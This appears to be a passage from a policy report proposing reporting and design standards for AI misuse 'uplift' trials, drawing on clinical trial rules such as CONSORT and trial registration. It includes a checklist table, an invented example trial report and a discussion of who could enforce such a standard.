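Economists have long studied treatments whose effects spread from person to person. When Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer tested deworming drugs in Kenya, they assigned whole schools to treatment, because a treated child infects fewer classmates. Medicine also runs such cluster trials, but economists have more practice with natural experiments, which will be useful if people refuse to join a control group that can't use AI. The American Economic Association runs a registry for social science trials, one of several that McCaslin and colleagues suggest for uplift studies.

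Uplift researchers can borrow methods from psychology for checking what a test measures. A trial that scores "planning ability" needs these checks much more than a medical trial that counts deaths. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers validate a scoring guide against expert judgement, try it on a small group, and report how well independent graders agree. It suggests a minimum intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 means perfect agreement.

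Psychologists also helped develop Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the paper before anyone knows the results. This would suit misuse trials because a sponsor could not easily withhold an unwelcome finding, but the plan might be too sensitive for ordinary reviewers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI institutes review such plans before data collection and keep them in a secure repository. Those institutes would also have to commit to publishing at least the main result, or the sponsor could still withhold it.

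Software engineers are used to products that change every week. They record the exact version of each component and log what users do, so they can often tell which change caused a problem. Companies that run large online experiments also choose an "overall evaluation criterion", one measure tied to the decision they face. Another useful model is the empirical standards from ACM SIGSOFT, a professional group for software engineering researchers. These standards separate essential features of a study from desirable ones, and list criticisms that reviewers should not make. A similar list in an uplift standard could stop reviewers from rejecting a trial merely because participants knew they had a chatbot.

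*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* provides a checklist for reporting human performance on tests that researchers also give to models, and uses it to review 115 of these human baselines. The internet-only arm of an uplift study is also a human baseline, so an uplift standard could reuse much of the checklist's wording.

### Keep, adapt or add

The table below is this report's own synthesis of the proposals and evidence in earlier sections. No organisation has adopted it. The last column shows whether each item is a reporting rule or a design rule.

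| Decision | Item | Clinical rule | Problem in uplift studies | Wording needed | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | Allocation | Describe how the team generated and concealed the random sequence | Recruiters can favour one arm, as in any trial | State who generated the sequence, how, and when staff could first see each assignment. | Reporting |
| Keep | Registration | Register the trial before enrolling anyone | A sponsor can hide trials that found uplift | Register the plan before enrolment. Give the registry, number and date. | Design |
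| Keep | Primary outcome | Name it in advance and explain any change | A sponsor can stress whichever outcome shows least uplift | Fix one primary outcome and its scoring rule before the trial. Date and explain every change. | Design |
| Keep | Participant flow | Account for everyone in each arm | People may quit one arm more often than the other | For each arm, give the numbers assigned, lost and analysed, with reasons. | Reporting |
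| Keep | Harm to participants | Report harms in each arm | Bad advice from a model can injure people | Report injuries, distress and privacy breaches in each arm, even if there were none. | Reporting |
| Adapt | Estimand | Define the effect and the handling of disrupting events | The provider may change the model or its refusals during the trial | Define the effect in advance, including how you will treat updates, new refusals and people who stop using the AI. | Design |
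| Adapt | Model and safeguards | State the version of the AI tool | One name can cover many versions, settings and filters | For each model, give the version, dates, settings, system prompt and active safeguards. | Reporting |
| Adapt | Control | Justify the comparison treatment | Everyday tools now contain AI | Match the control to the decision. List its tools, with dates, and any AI features you could not remove. | Design |
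| Adapt | AI skill | Report the skill of the people who deliver the treatment | Participants operate the AI themselves, and practised users may gain more | Measure AI skill before assignment, balance the arms on it, and describe any training. | Design |
| Adapt | Population proxy | State who could take part | Nobody can recruit real attackers | Name the people whom participants stand in for. Compare the two on skill, motivation, time, resources and teamwork. | Reporting |
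| Adapt | Task validity | Justify any surrogate endpoint | A safe task replaces the dangerous one | Name the real step that the task represents, the evidence for the link, and what the task leaves out. | Reporting |
| Adapt | Blinding | State who did not know the assignments | Participants know they have a chatbot | Blind assessors and analysts. If people grade the work, report how often they can guess the arm. | Design |
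| Adapt | Contamination and spillover | Report adherence | Control participants can use AI on a phone or hear its advice from others | Keep the arms apart and measure AI use in both. Estimate the effects of assignment and of use. | Design |
| Adapt | Ability to detect help | Show that the trial could detect a real difference | If nobody can finish the task, every model looks safe | Include a small arm with help known to work, or explain why you did not. | Design |
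| Adapt | Margin for meaningful uplift | Set a margin for a non-inferiority trial | Readers mistake a small trial's null result for safety | Set and justify the smallest rise that matters. Claim safety only if the interval excludes it. | Design |
| Adapt | Funding and control | Disclose funding and conflicts of interest | The developer may pay, supply the model and edit the paper | List the developer's money, model access and staff, anyone who could block publication, and the sponsor's other trials of the model. | Reporting |
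| Adapt | Security redactions | State where readers can find the protocol and data | Some details would help an attacker | Mark each gap, give the reason, and name an outsider who has read the missing part. | Reporting |
| Add | Tools and elicitation | No specific rule | Search, code tools and better prompts change what a model can do | List the AI arm's tools and the time staff spent getting the best from the model. | Reporting |
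| Add | AI alone | None | A model may outperform the people who use it | Where the task allows, test the model without a person and report the score. | Design |
| Add | Decision rule | None | A company can reinterpret an unwelcome result | Before the trial, state which results would change the decision, and how. | Design |
| Add | Expiry | None | New models and more skilled users make results out of date | Give the date or event after which nobody should rely on the result. | Reporting |

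The dates in the row on the model matter because a study's plans can change. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* described the Active Site trial as a test of access to "a leading multimodal AI model". By the end of the trial, the AI arm had used several models from three companies.

The row on redactions will probably cause the most argument. Authors following the *CONSORT 2025 checklist of information to include when reporting a randomised trial* (2025) state where and how readers can get participants' data, the statistical code and other materials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is much more restrictive. Developers would normally publish the research question, a profile of participants, the main findings and the limitations. They would share an uplift study's detailed methods only with trusted experts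 or keep them private, and disclose specific model weaknesses only to those who need to know.

The right disclosure tier for several kinds of information, including the models tested and the main findings, can depend on the results. This makes sense if a trial uncovers a dangerous weakness, but it also lets a company decide how much to reveal after it knows whether the findings are embarrassing. A standard should require researchers to write the redaction plan before the trial and have an outsider approve any later change.

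The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* an ability. They are right, because such a developer has fewer dangerous details to protect and its claim needs more evidence. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold: safety-critical datasets, adversarial testing insights that could help malicious actors, and test questions that could leak into a model's training data. Evaluators can report a study's sample size without revealing any of these.

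The table requires evidence of task validity but no particular score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests describing every task by 18 features, such as complexity and the chemistry it requires, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. Its appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25. At that minimum, uplift on a stand-in task would explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the task it stands in for. The main text gives a stricter example of 25% of the variation. The appendix also calculates an 88% chance that one stand-in is valid, but the paper acknowledges that the parameters are made up. The idea is worth testing, but it is too early to put any of these numbers in a standard.

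### One trial, reported twice

A company that has tested whether its model helps beginners break into computer networks might publish this:

> We ran a controlled uplift study with participants from a range of backgrounds. Those with access to our model did not perform significantly better than those using standard resources. The model therefore provides no meaningful uplift.

Readers can't tell how many people took part, what they did or what "standard resources" were. Here is the same invented trial, reported according to the table:

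> In March 2026, we randomly assigned 140 adults with no security training: 60 to model M3 and the internet, 60 to the internet alone, and 20 to the internet and a professional coach. Everyone first took a two-hour chatbot lesson. After enrolment closed, a computer made all the assignments, balancing the arms by scores on a test of chatbot skills, and staff saw the assignments only then. Participants had four days to retrieve a file from a practice network. This is one step of a real intrusion, and it leaves out choosing a target and avoiding detection. We have no evidence that success predicts success in a real attack. Participants stand in for unskilled criminals working alone, who may have more time, stronger motives and better equipment. The AI arm used M3 version 3.1 with its standard settings and system prompt, web search and a code tool. Staff spent 40 hours improving this setup. The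 model could refuse requests, but we switched off its outer filters. The version and its refusals did not change during the trial. If they had, we would still have counted all outcomes, as we did for people who stopped using M3. In the control arm, we blocked chatbots and AI search summaries but could not remove web pages written with AI. Ten of 60 people succeeded with M3 (16.7%) and six of 60 without it (10%), a difference of 6.7 points (95% confidence interval −5 to 19). With a coach, 11 of 20 succeeded. M3 alone succeeded in four of 20 runs. Three people in the AI arm and two in the control arm left early because of other commitments, and we counted them as failures. The arms worked in separate buildings. Screen recordings show that 55 people in the AI arm and three in the control arm used AI, so we estimate the effect of using it at about 8 points. A program scored the outcome, and the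 analyst did not know which arm was which. Nobody reported an injury, distress or a privacy breach. Our risk policy requires extra safeguards if M3 raises success by 5 points. We had decided to remove the outer filters only if the trial ruled out such a rise. The trial did not rule it out, so the filters stay on. Nobody should rely on this result after September 2026, or once we release a stronger model. M3's developer paid for the trial, employed the staff and could have blocked publication. It has run one other trial of M3. We registered the plan, including the outcome and its scoring, on 16 February (entry 0412 in a public registry). We have withheld the network's design for safety reasons, but an outside reviewer has read it and confirms that we followed the plan.

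The second version still fits on about a page, and most of it could have been written before the first participant arrived. The first version presented a non-significant difference as proof of safety, but the second uses the same data to show that M3 may have raised success by much more than the company's limit.

The trial is too small to support a safety claim, however well it is reported. Even if M3 had no effect, the company would need about 620 people in each of the two main arms to rule out a 5-point rise from a 10% success rate, with 90% power and a one-sided 5% error rate.

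### Is it too early for a checklist?

Some researchers may worry that a standard written now would keep current practices in place after they stop making sense. Most current trials are designed for a person who asks a chatbot questions and then does the work. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that more autonomous systems may change how people and AI interact in ways it can't anticipate. If an AI agent does nearly all the work, a participant's prompting skill will matter less, and the result from testing the AI alone may become the main one.

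This is a good reason to avoid fixing numbers, such as the framework's 0.005 significance threshold or a single margin for every kind of misuse, but a weak reason to delay the items that medicine has used for decades. Researchers will need to conceal assignments and count dropouts however AI changes. The newer items could come up for review, perhaps every 12 months, and lapse unless somebody renews them. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to find mistakes in it. The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, a set of open-science rules for journals, appeared in 2015 and were substantially updated in 2025. AI safety can also start with a first version and revise it, but will have to do so faster.

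The burden on small teams is a more serious objection. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that some teams may find its demands challenging. It notes, for instance, that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many participants as testing the main effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a Los Alamos pilot, had ten participants and could not have met such a requirement. Its observations were still worth publishing, and a standard that discouraged similar pilots would do harm.

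STREAM sets both a minimum and a full level for each criterion. According to the uplift-trial framework, partial adoption probably wouldn't work, because its guidelines depend on one another and strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. Preregistration, for example, gives weak protection against selective reporting if researchers don't disclose all their outcomes. Its proposed alternative is to make full adoption easier, with templates, training and sample-size calculators.

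Their doubt is justified if a standard adds up points. A trial could meet 20 of the 21 items in the table and still be useless as evidence of safety because the company chose its margin after seeing the data. But tiers can work if each one limits what researchers may claim. To reach the minimum tier, a team would meet all ten reporting items and state which of the 11 design items it had followed. It could then publish its results but not claim that a model is safe. To make that claim, it would have to reach the full tier by meeting every item that applies. A ten-person pilot could reach the minimum tier with a few pages of writing, but a company citing a trial as grounds for removing safeguards would need the full tier.

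Checklists also encourage box-ticking. In the *BMJ Open* experiment, authors submitted completed CONSORT forms with incomplete papers. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. An empty sentence can answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?", but it is harder to bluff about whether somebody independent reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two real reports with a late draft of their checklist, then clarified the wording. Uplift researchers should do the same with any draft standard and publish how often the scorers disagreed.

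Reporting guidelines are most useful early in research, according to *The CONSORT reporting checklist* from the EQUATOR Network, an organisation that promotes good reporting of health research. An uplift team could write its report before enrolling anyone, leaving blanks only for what happens during the trial. A team that can't fill in the margin or the decision rule at that stage isn't ready to start.

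Complying with a standard, even honestly, can make a bad study look official. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. An uplift standard should include the same warning and forbid companies from advertising compliance as evidence of safety. Someone outside the company should also decide whether its report complies.

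## Who could agree on a standard and get it followed?

In 1994, medicine was roughly where AI safety is now, with partial proposals and no agreed standard. Two groups had independently published requirements for reporting randomized trials. Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, suggested that they combine their work, and in 1996 they produced the first CONSORT statement, with 21 items. *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials* (Altman, 1996) announced that the *BMJ* would require authors to follow the statement from 1 January 1997 and to submit a checklist showing where the paper addressed each item. *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and some other journals adopted it too. Some of the people who wrote the statement were journal editors, so they could also enforce it.

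### Surveys, meetings and drafts

CONSORT's developers now consult far more people, using the Delphi method. They send a list of possible items to a large group of experts, who rate each one and comment. The developers then revise the list, report the results and ask again. The experts answer separately, so a few confident speakers can't dominate as they might in a meeting.

For the 2025 revision, Hopewell and colleagues began by collecting published criticisms of the 2010 version. Their survey had 317 participants in the first round, 303 in the second and 290 in the third. The first round included 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives, with some people in more than one category. Thirty invited experts then discussed the results at a two-day online meeting. They held anonymous polls on disputed items, but these were only advisory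 and required no fixed level of support. A smaller executive group settled the wording and sent the draft to the 30 experts for comment. The revision took more than five years, from January 2020 to April 2025.

In *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (2010), Moher, Schulz and colleagues give the EQUATOR Network's advice for anyone starting such a project. They describe 18 steps, from checking whether an existing guideline would do to evaluating the new one after publication. They recommend no more than about 30 people at the main meeting, because larger groups discuss less freely. They also recommend a long companion document that gives the reason for each item and an example of good reporting, since a checklist alone can look dogmatic.

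Moher and colleagues give pilot testing surprisingly little attention, calling it "worth considering" and mentioning a case in which students tried out a draft checklist for systematic reviews. An uplift standard needs a more serious test because most of its new items have no track record.

The process is cheap compared with a large trial. The guidance suggests budgeting at least C$10,000 for preparation, about C$75,000 for the main meeting and at least C$35,000 for the writing group, or C$120,000 in total at 2010 prices. Even twice that amount would be a small fraction of the $1.9 million spent on the Active Site trial.

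### What gave the rules force

Getting trials registered took enforcement as well as agreement. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would refuse to publish unregistered trials. The policy applied to trials starting after 1 July 2005 and gave older ones until 13 September to register. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that researchers and sponsors feared paperwork and the loss of competitive secrets. But the largest registry grew from 13,153 trials before the policy to 22,714 a month after it took effect, and to more than 40,000 by April 2007.

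Papers followed the rule much more often in journals whose editors had made it. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* looked at trials published in November 2010. In the committee's own journals, 38 of 39 papers (97%) gave a registration number. In other journals that followed the committee's requirements, 95 of 190 (50%) did. Some of the remaining papers may have described registered trials and left out the number, but an editor who enforced the rule would have asked for it.

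Deadlines can also produce a rush that doesn't last. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations in Japan peaked around September 2005, then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Part of the peak was probably a backlog of older trials. Funders can help, but after a government research programme made registration a condition for grant applicants from April 2007, monthly registrations stayed low for another year.

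US law went further in 2007 by requiring many sponsors to register their trials and post the results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of approved psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law. Registration rose from 64% to 100%, and reporting of results in the registry rose from 10% to 100%. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten went unpublished and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. Researchers published all six such trials under the new law, one of them misleadingly. Six trials is a small sample, and these sponsors had an unusually strong reason to obey because they all wanted a regulator to approve their drug.

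Researchers posted results in the US registry for 46% of 1,091 trials linked to seven California universities, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The same paper cites a rate of 77% for trials under legal mandates. The law may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how many staff they have for paperwork.

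The FDA (2026) estimates that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered by the law have no results in the registry. In March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone in the previous five years (RAPS, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). It does issue formal notices, including letters to two companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

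Europe has a similar problem. A regulation that took effect in 2022 requires sponsors to post a scientific summary of their results and a lay summary. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a study in which fewer than half of the mid- and late-stage drug trials with results due fully complied on time. Some sponsors uploaded a summary without the main outcome, and others blacked out the data. A registry that checks only whether a file exists would count both kinds of upload as compliant.

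Reminding sponsors to publish trial results seems to help. After Belgium's regulator contacted sponsors about 577 trials with overdue results, the sponsors uploaded results for 45% of the trials, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. In Denmark, sponsors published about 230 of roughly 300 missing results after similar pressure. Some would have done so anyway, but sending a reminder takes little effort. The European Medicines Agency now emails sponsors when results fall due and shows national regulators which results are late, according to TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*.

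### Who has that power in AI safety?

Journals have much less power over uplift studies. Without an editor's approval, an AI company can publish a trial in its own system card, and independent researchers can post a preprint. Journals and conferences could require registration for the papers they publish, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, already makes authors complete a checklist. But a registration requirement would mostly affect academics and would not cover the trials behind release decisions.

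*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the US law on reporting trial results covers certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices, but not studies of behavioural treatments. A trial of whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory involves no medical product, so the law doesn't require its sponsor to register it.

Paskov and colleagues point to three newer laws that deal with AI evaluations: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU also has a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

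| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Evaluate serious risks with state-of-the-art methods, and send the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, a report | "Human uplift studies" are only one example of a suitable method, and the public may get just a summary | Published in July 2025; signing is voluntary |
| SB 53 | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | Any method, any sample size and any level of detail in the summary | In effect since January 2026 |
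| RAISE Act | Publish safety information under rules close to California's | Much the same | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules requires a company to run an uplift study. If a company does run one, a sentence saying that participants with the model did "significantly better" might well count as a summary under SB 53. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further and required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate their tests. The governor signed it on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

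The rules do leave room for a standard. The AI Act requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If a credible uplift standard existed, the AI Office could ask a company why it had not used it. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine providers from August 2026. The code also calls for rigorous methods and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they approach "industry-consensus best practices", and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could still say it had considered and rejected the standard, but it would have to say so publicly.

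SB 53 also has a useful rule on secrecy. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Government AI institutes have the expertise to help write a standard and check whether companies follow it. But the British and American institutes have tested models by agreement with developers, so a company that dislikes their conditions may be able to refuse to cooperate. The institutes could require registration for any uplift study they fund or join.

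The Frontier Model Forum could act fastest, since its members include the companies that run many of these trials. If they agreed to register every uplift trial before enrolling participants, outsiders would at least know which results were missing. But the Forum depends on its members for money and can't easily punish them.

Funders have more power over independent teams. They could withhold the final payment until the researchers post their results, which would probably work better than a condition that applies only at the application stage. This would not affect trials that companies fund themselves.

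### Voluntary or mandatory?

The case for a voluntary standard is that uplift studies are changing quickly and nobody has tested the new rules. A legislature that wrote a particular sample size or control group into law might take years to correct a mistake. Companies may also share more with a group they trust than with a regulator that can fine them.

Experience in medicine suggests that people often ignore voluntary rules when following them is inconvenient. Even university researchers often don't comply, and they have less to lose from publication than a company with an unwelcome uplift result. Registration and the reporting of a few basic facts, such as the number of people in each arm and the result for the main outcome, should therefore become mandatory first. These requirements take little effort to meet, change little from one model to the next and are hard to misuse. The detailed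 design rules can stay voluntary until several teams have tried them.

A reporting law would also lead some AI companies to skip trials, because a company that runs no trial has no bad results to publish. Medicine largely avoids this problem because a drug company can't normally get a new drug approved without running trials, whereas an AI company can release a model without an uplift study. A mandatory rule should therefore require developers of the most capable models either to run a trial or to explain publicly why they didn't. A company could still skip the trial for a weaker model if the results could not change any decision.

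### Keeping developers from writing their own rules

Companies had a part in medicine's standards too. *The CONSORT statement* (Moher, Schulz and Altman, 2001) lists employees of two drug companies among its contributors, and four drug companies helped pay for the group's meetings. That version left a trial's source of funding off the checklist as desirable but not essential. There is no sign that the companies caused this omission, and the group also left out ethics approval and registration numbers, but readers can't rule it out. The current checklist covers both funding and registration.

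HDR UK's *Improving the quality of evidence of clinical trials for AI interventions* lists only charitable, public and research bodies as funders of CONSORT-AI. Regulators, editors and patients took part in developing it, alongside data scientists.

Excluding AI developers altogether would be a mistake. They know which settings change a model's behaviour, what they can safely disclose and how long a test delays a release. A standard written without them might require things no company could supply. Developers also have influence over independent researchers, who may depend on them for money or access to models. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said "the AI uplift world, it's still kind of small", and later interviewees mostly suggested people the team had already approached.

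Because the field is so small, a high voting threshold could let a few people block an item. If 30 people attend the final meeting and an item needs 80% support, the threshold used for CONSORT-AI, any seven can block it. If six of the 30 are developers and they all oppose an item, it passes only if all 24 others support it. With a two-thirds threshold, 20 of those 24 would be enough. The organisers should also publish the votes separately for developers, people with financial ties to them and everyone else, so that readers can see if a rule on publishing unwelcome results failed because only the first two groups opposed it.

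### A credible first attempt

A university group with experience of trial guidelines could lead the work, with a government AI institute as a partner and no money from developers. The group could also work with the Evals-consensus project, which already plans to use the Delphi method for AI evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines* offers its 33 guidelines as a blueprint for standard setting, and the group could combine them with STREAM and the relevant CONSORT items to make the first survey.

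A panel of about 100 would be realistic. *Development process of a consensus-driven CONSORT extension for randomised trials* reports 94 respondents in one round and 114 in the next for a more specialised extension, which covers trials whose design can change as results come in. There are probably too few uplift researchers to fill a panel that size, so the organisers would also need clinical trialists, psychologists, economists, security specialists and people who use the results to make decisions. Moher and colleagues recommend that at least a quarter of participants be experts in the subject.

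Five years would be far too long to spend agreeing on a standard, because the models and perhaps the way people use them would have changed by then. Two survey rounds, a two-day meeting and a pilot could fit into about nine months if the first version covered only the items that most trials need. In the pilot, one team could use the draft to plan a real trial while independent scorers applied it to published reports. The Active Site paper would be a good test because it doesn't report how many people were injured in each arm. If most scorers missed that omission, the organisers would need to rewrite the item on injuries.

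Moher and colleagues advise against small annual updates, which they think may be counterproductive, and prefer occasional major ones with clear version numbers. CONSORT's last two versions came out 15 years apart, which is too long for AI safety. The organisers could check the newer items every year but publish a new version only when an item no longer works, so that researchers don't constantly have to learn a new form.

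The group writing the standard should recruit enforcers before finishing it. The AI Office, the main funders, a few conference organisers and outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio could join the meeting and say in advance how they would use the resulting standard. Whoever runs the registry should be independent of the developers, publish a list of trials with overdue results, and email each sponsor before listing its trial.
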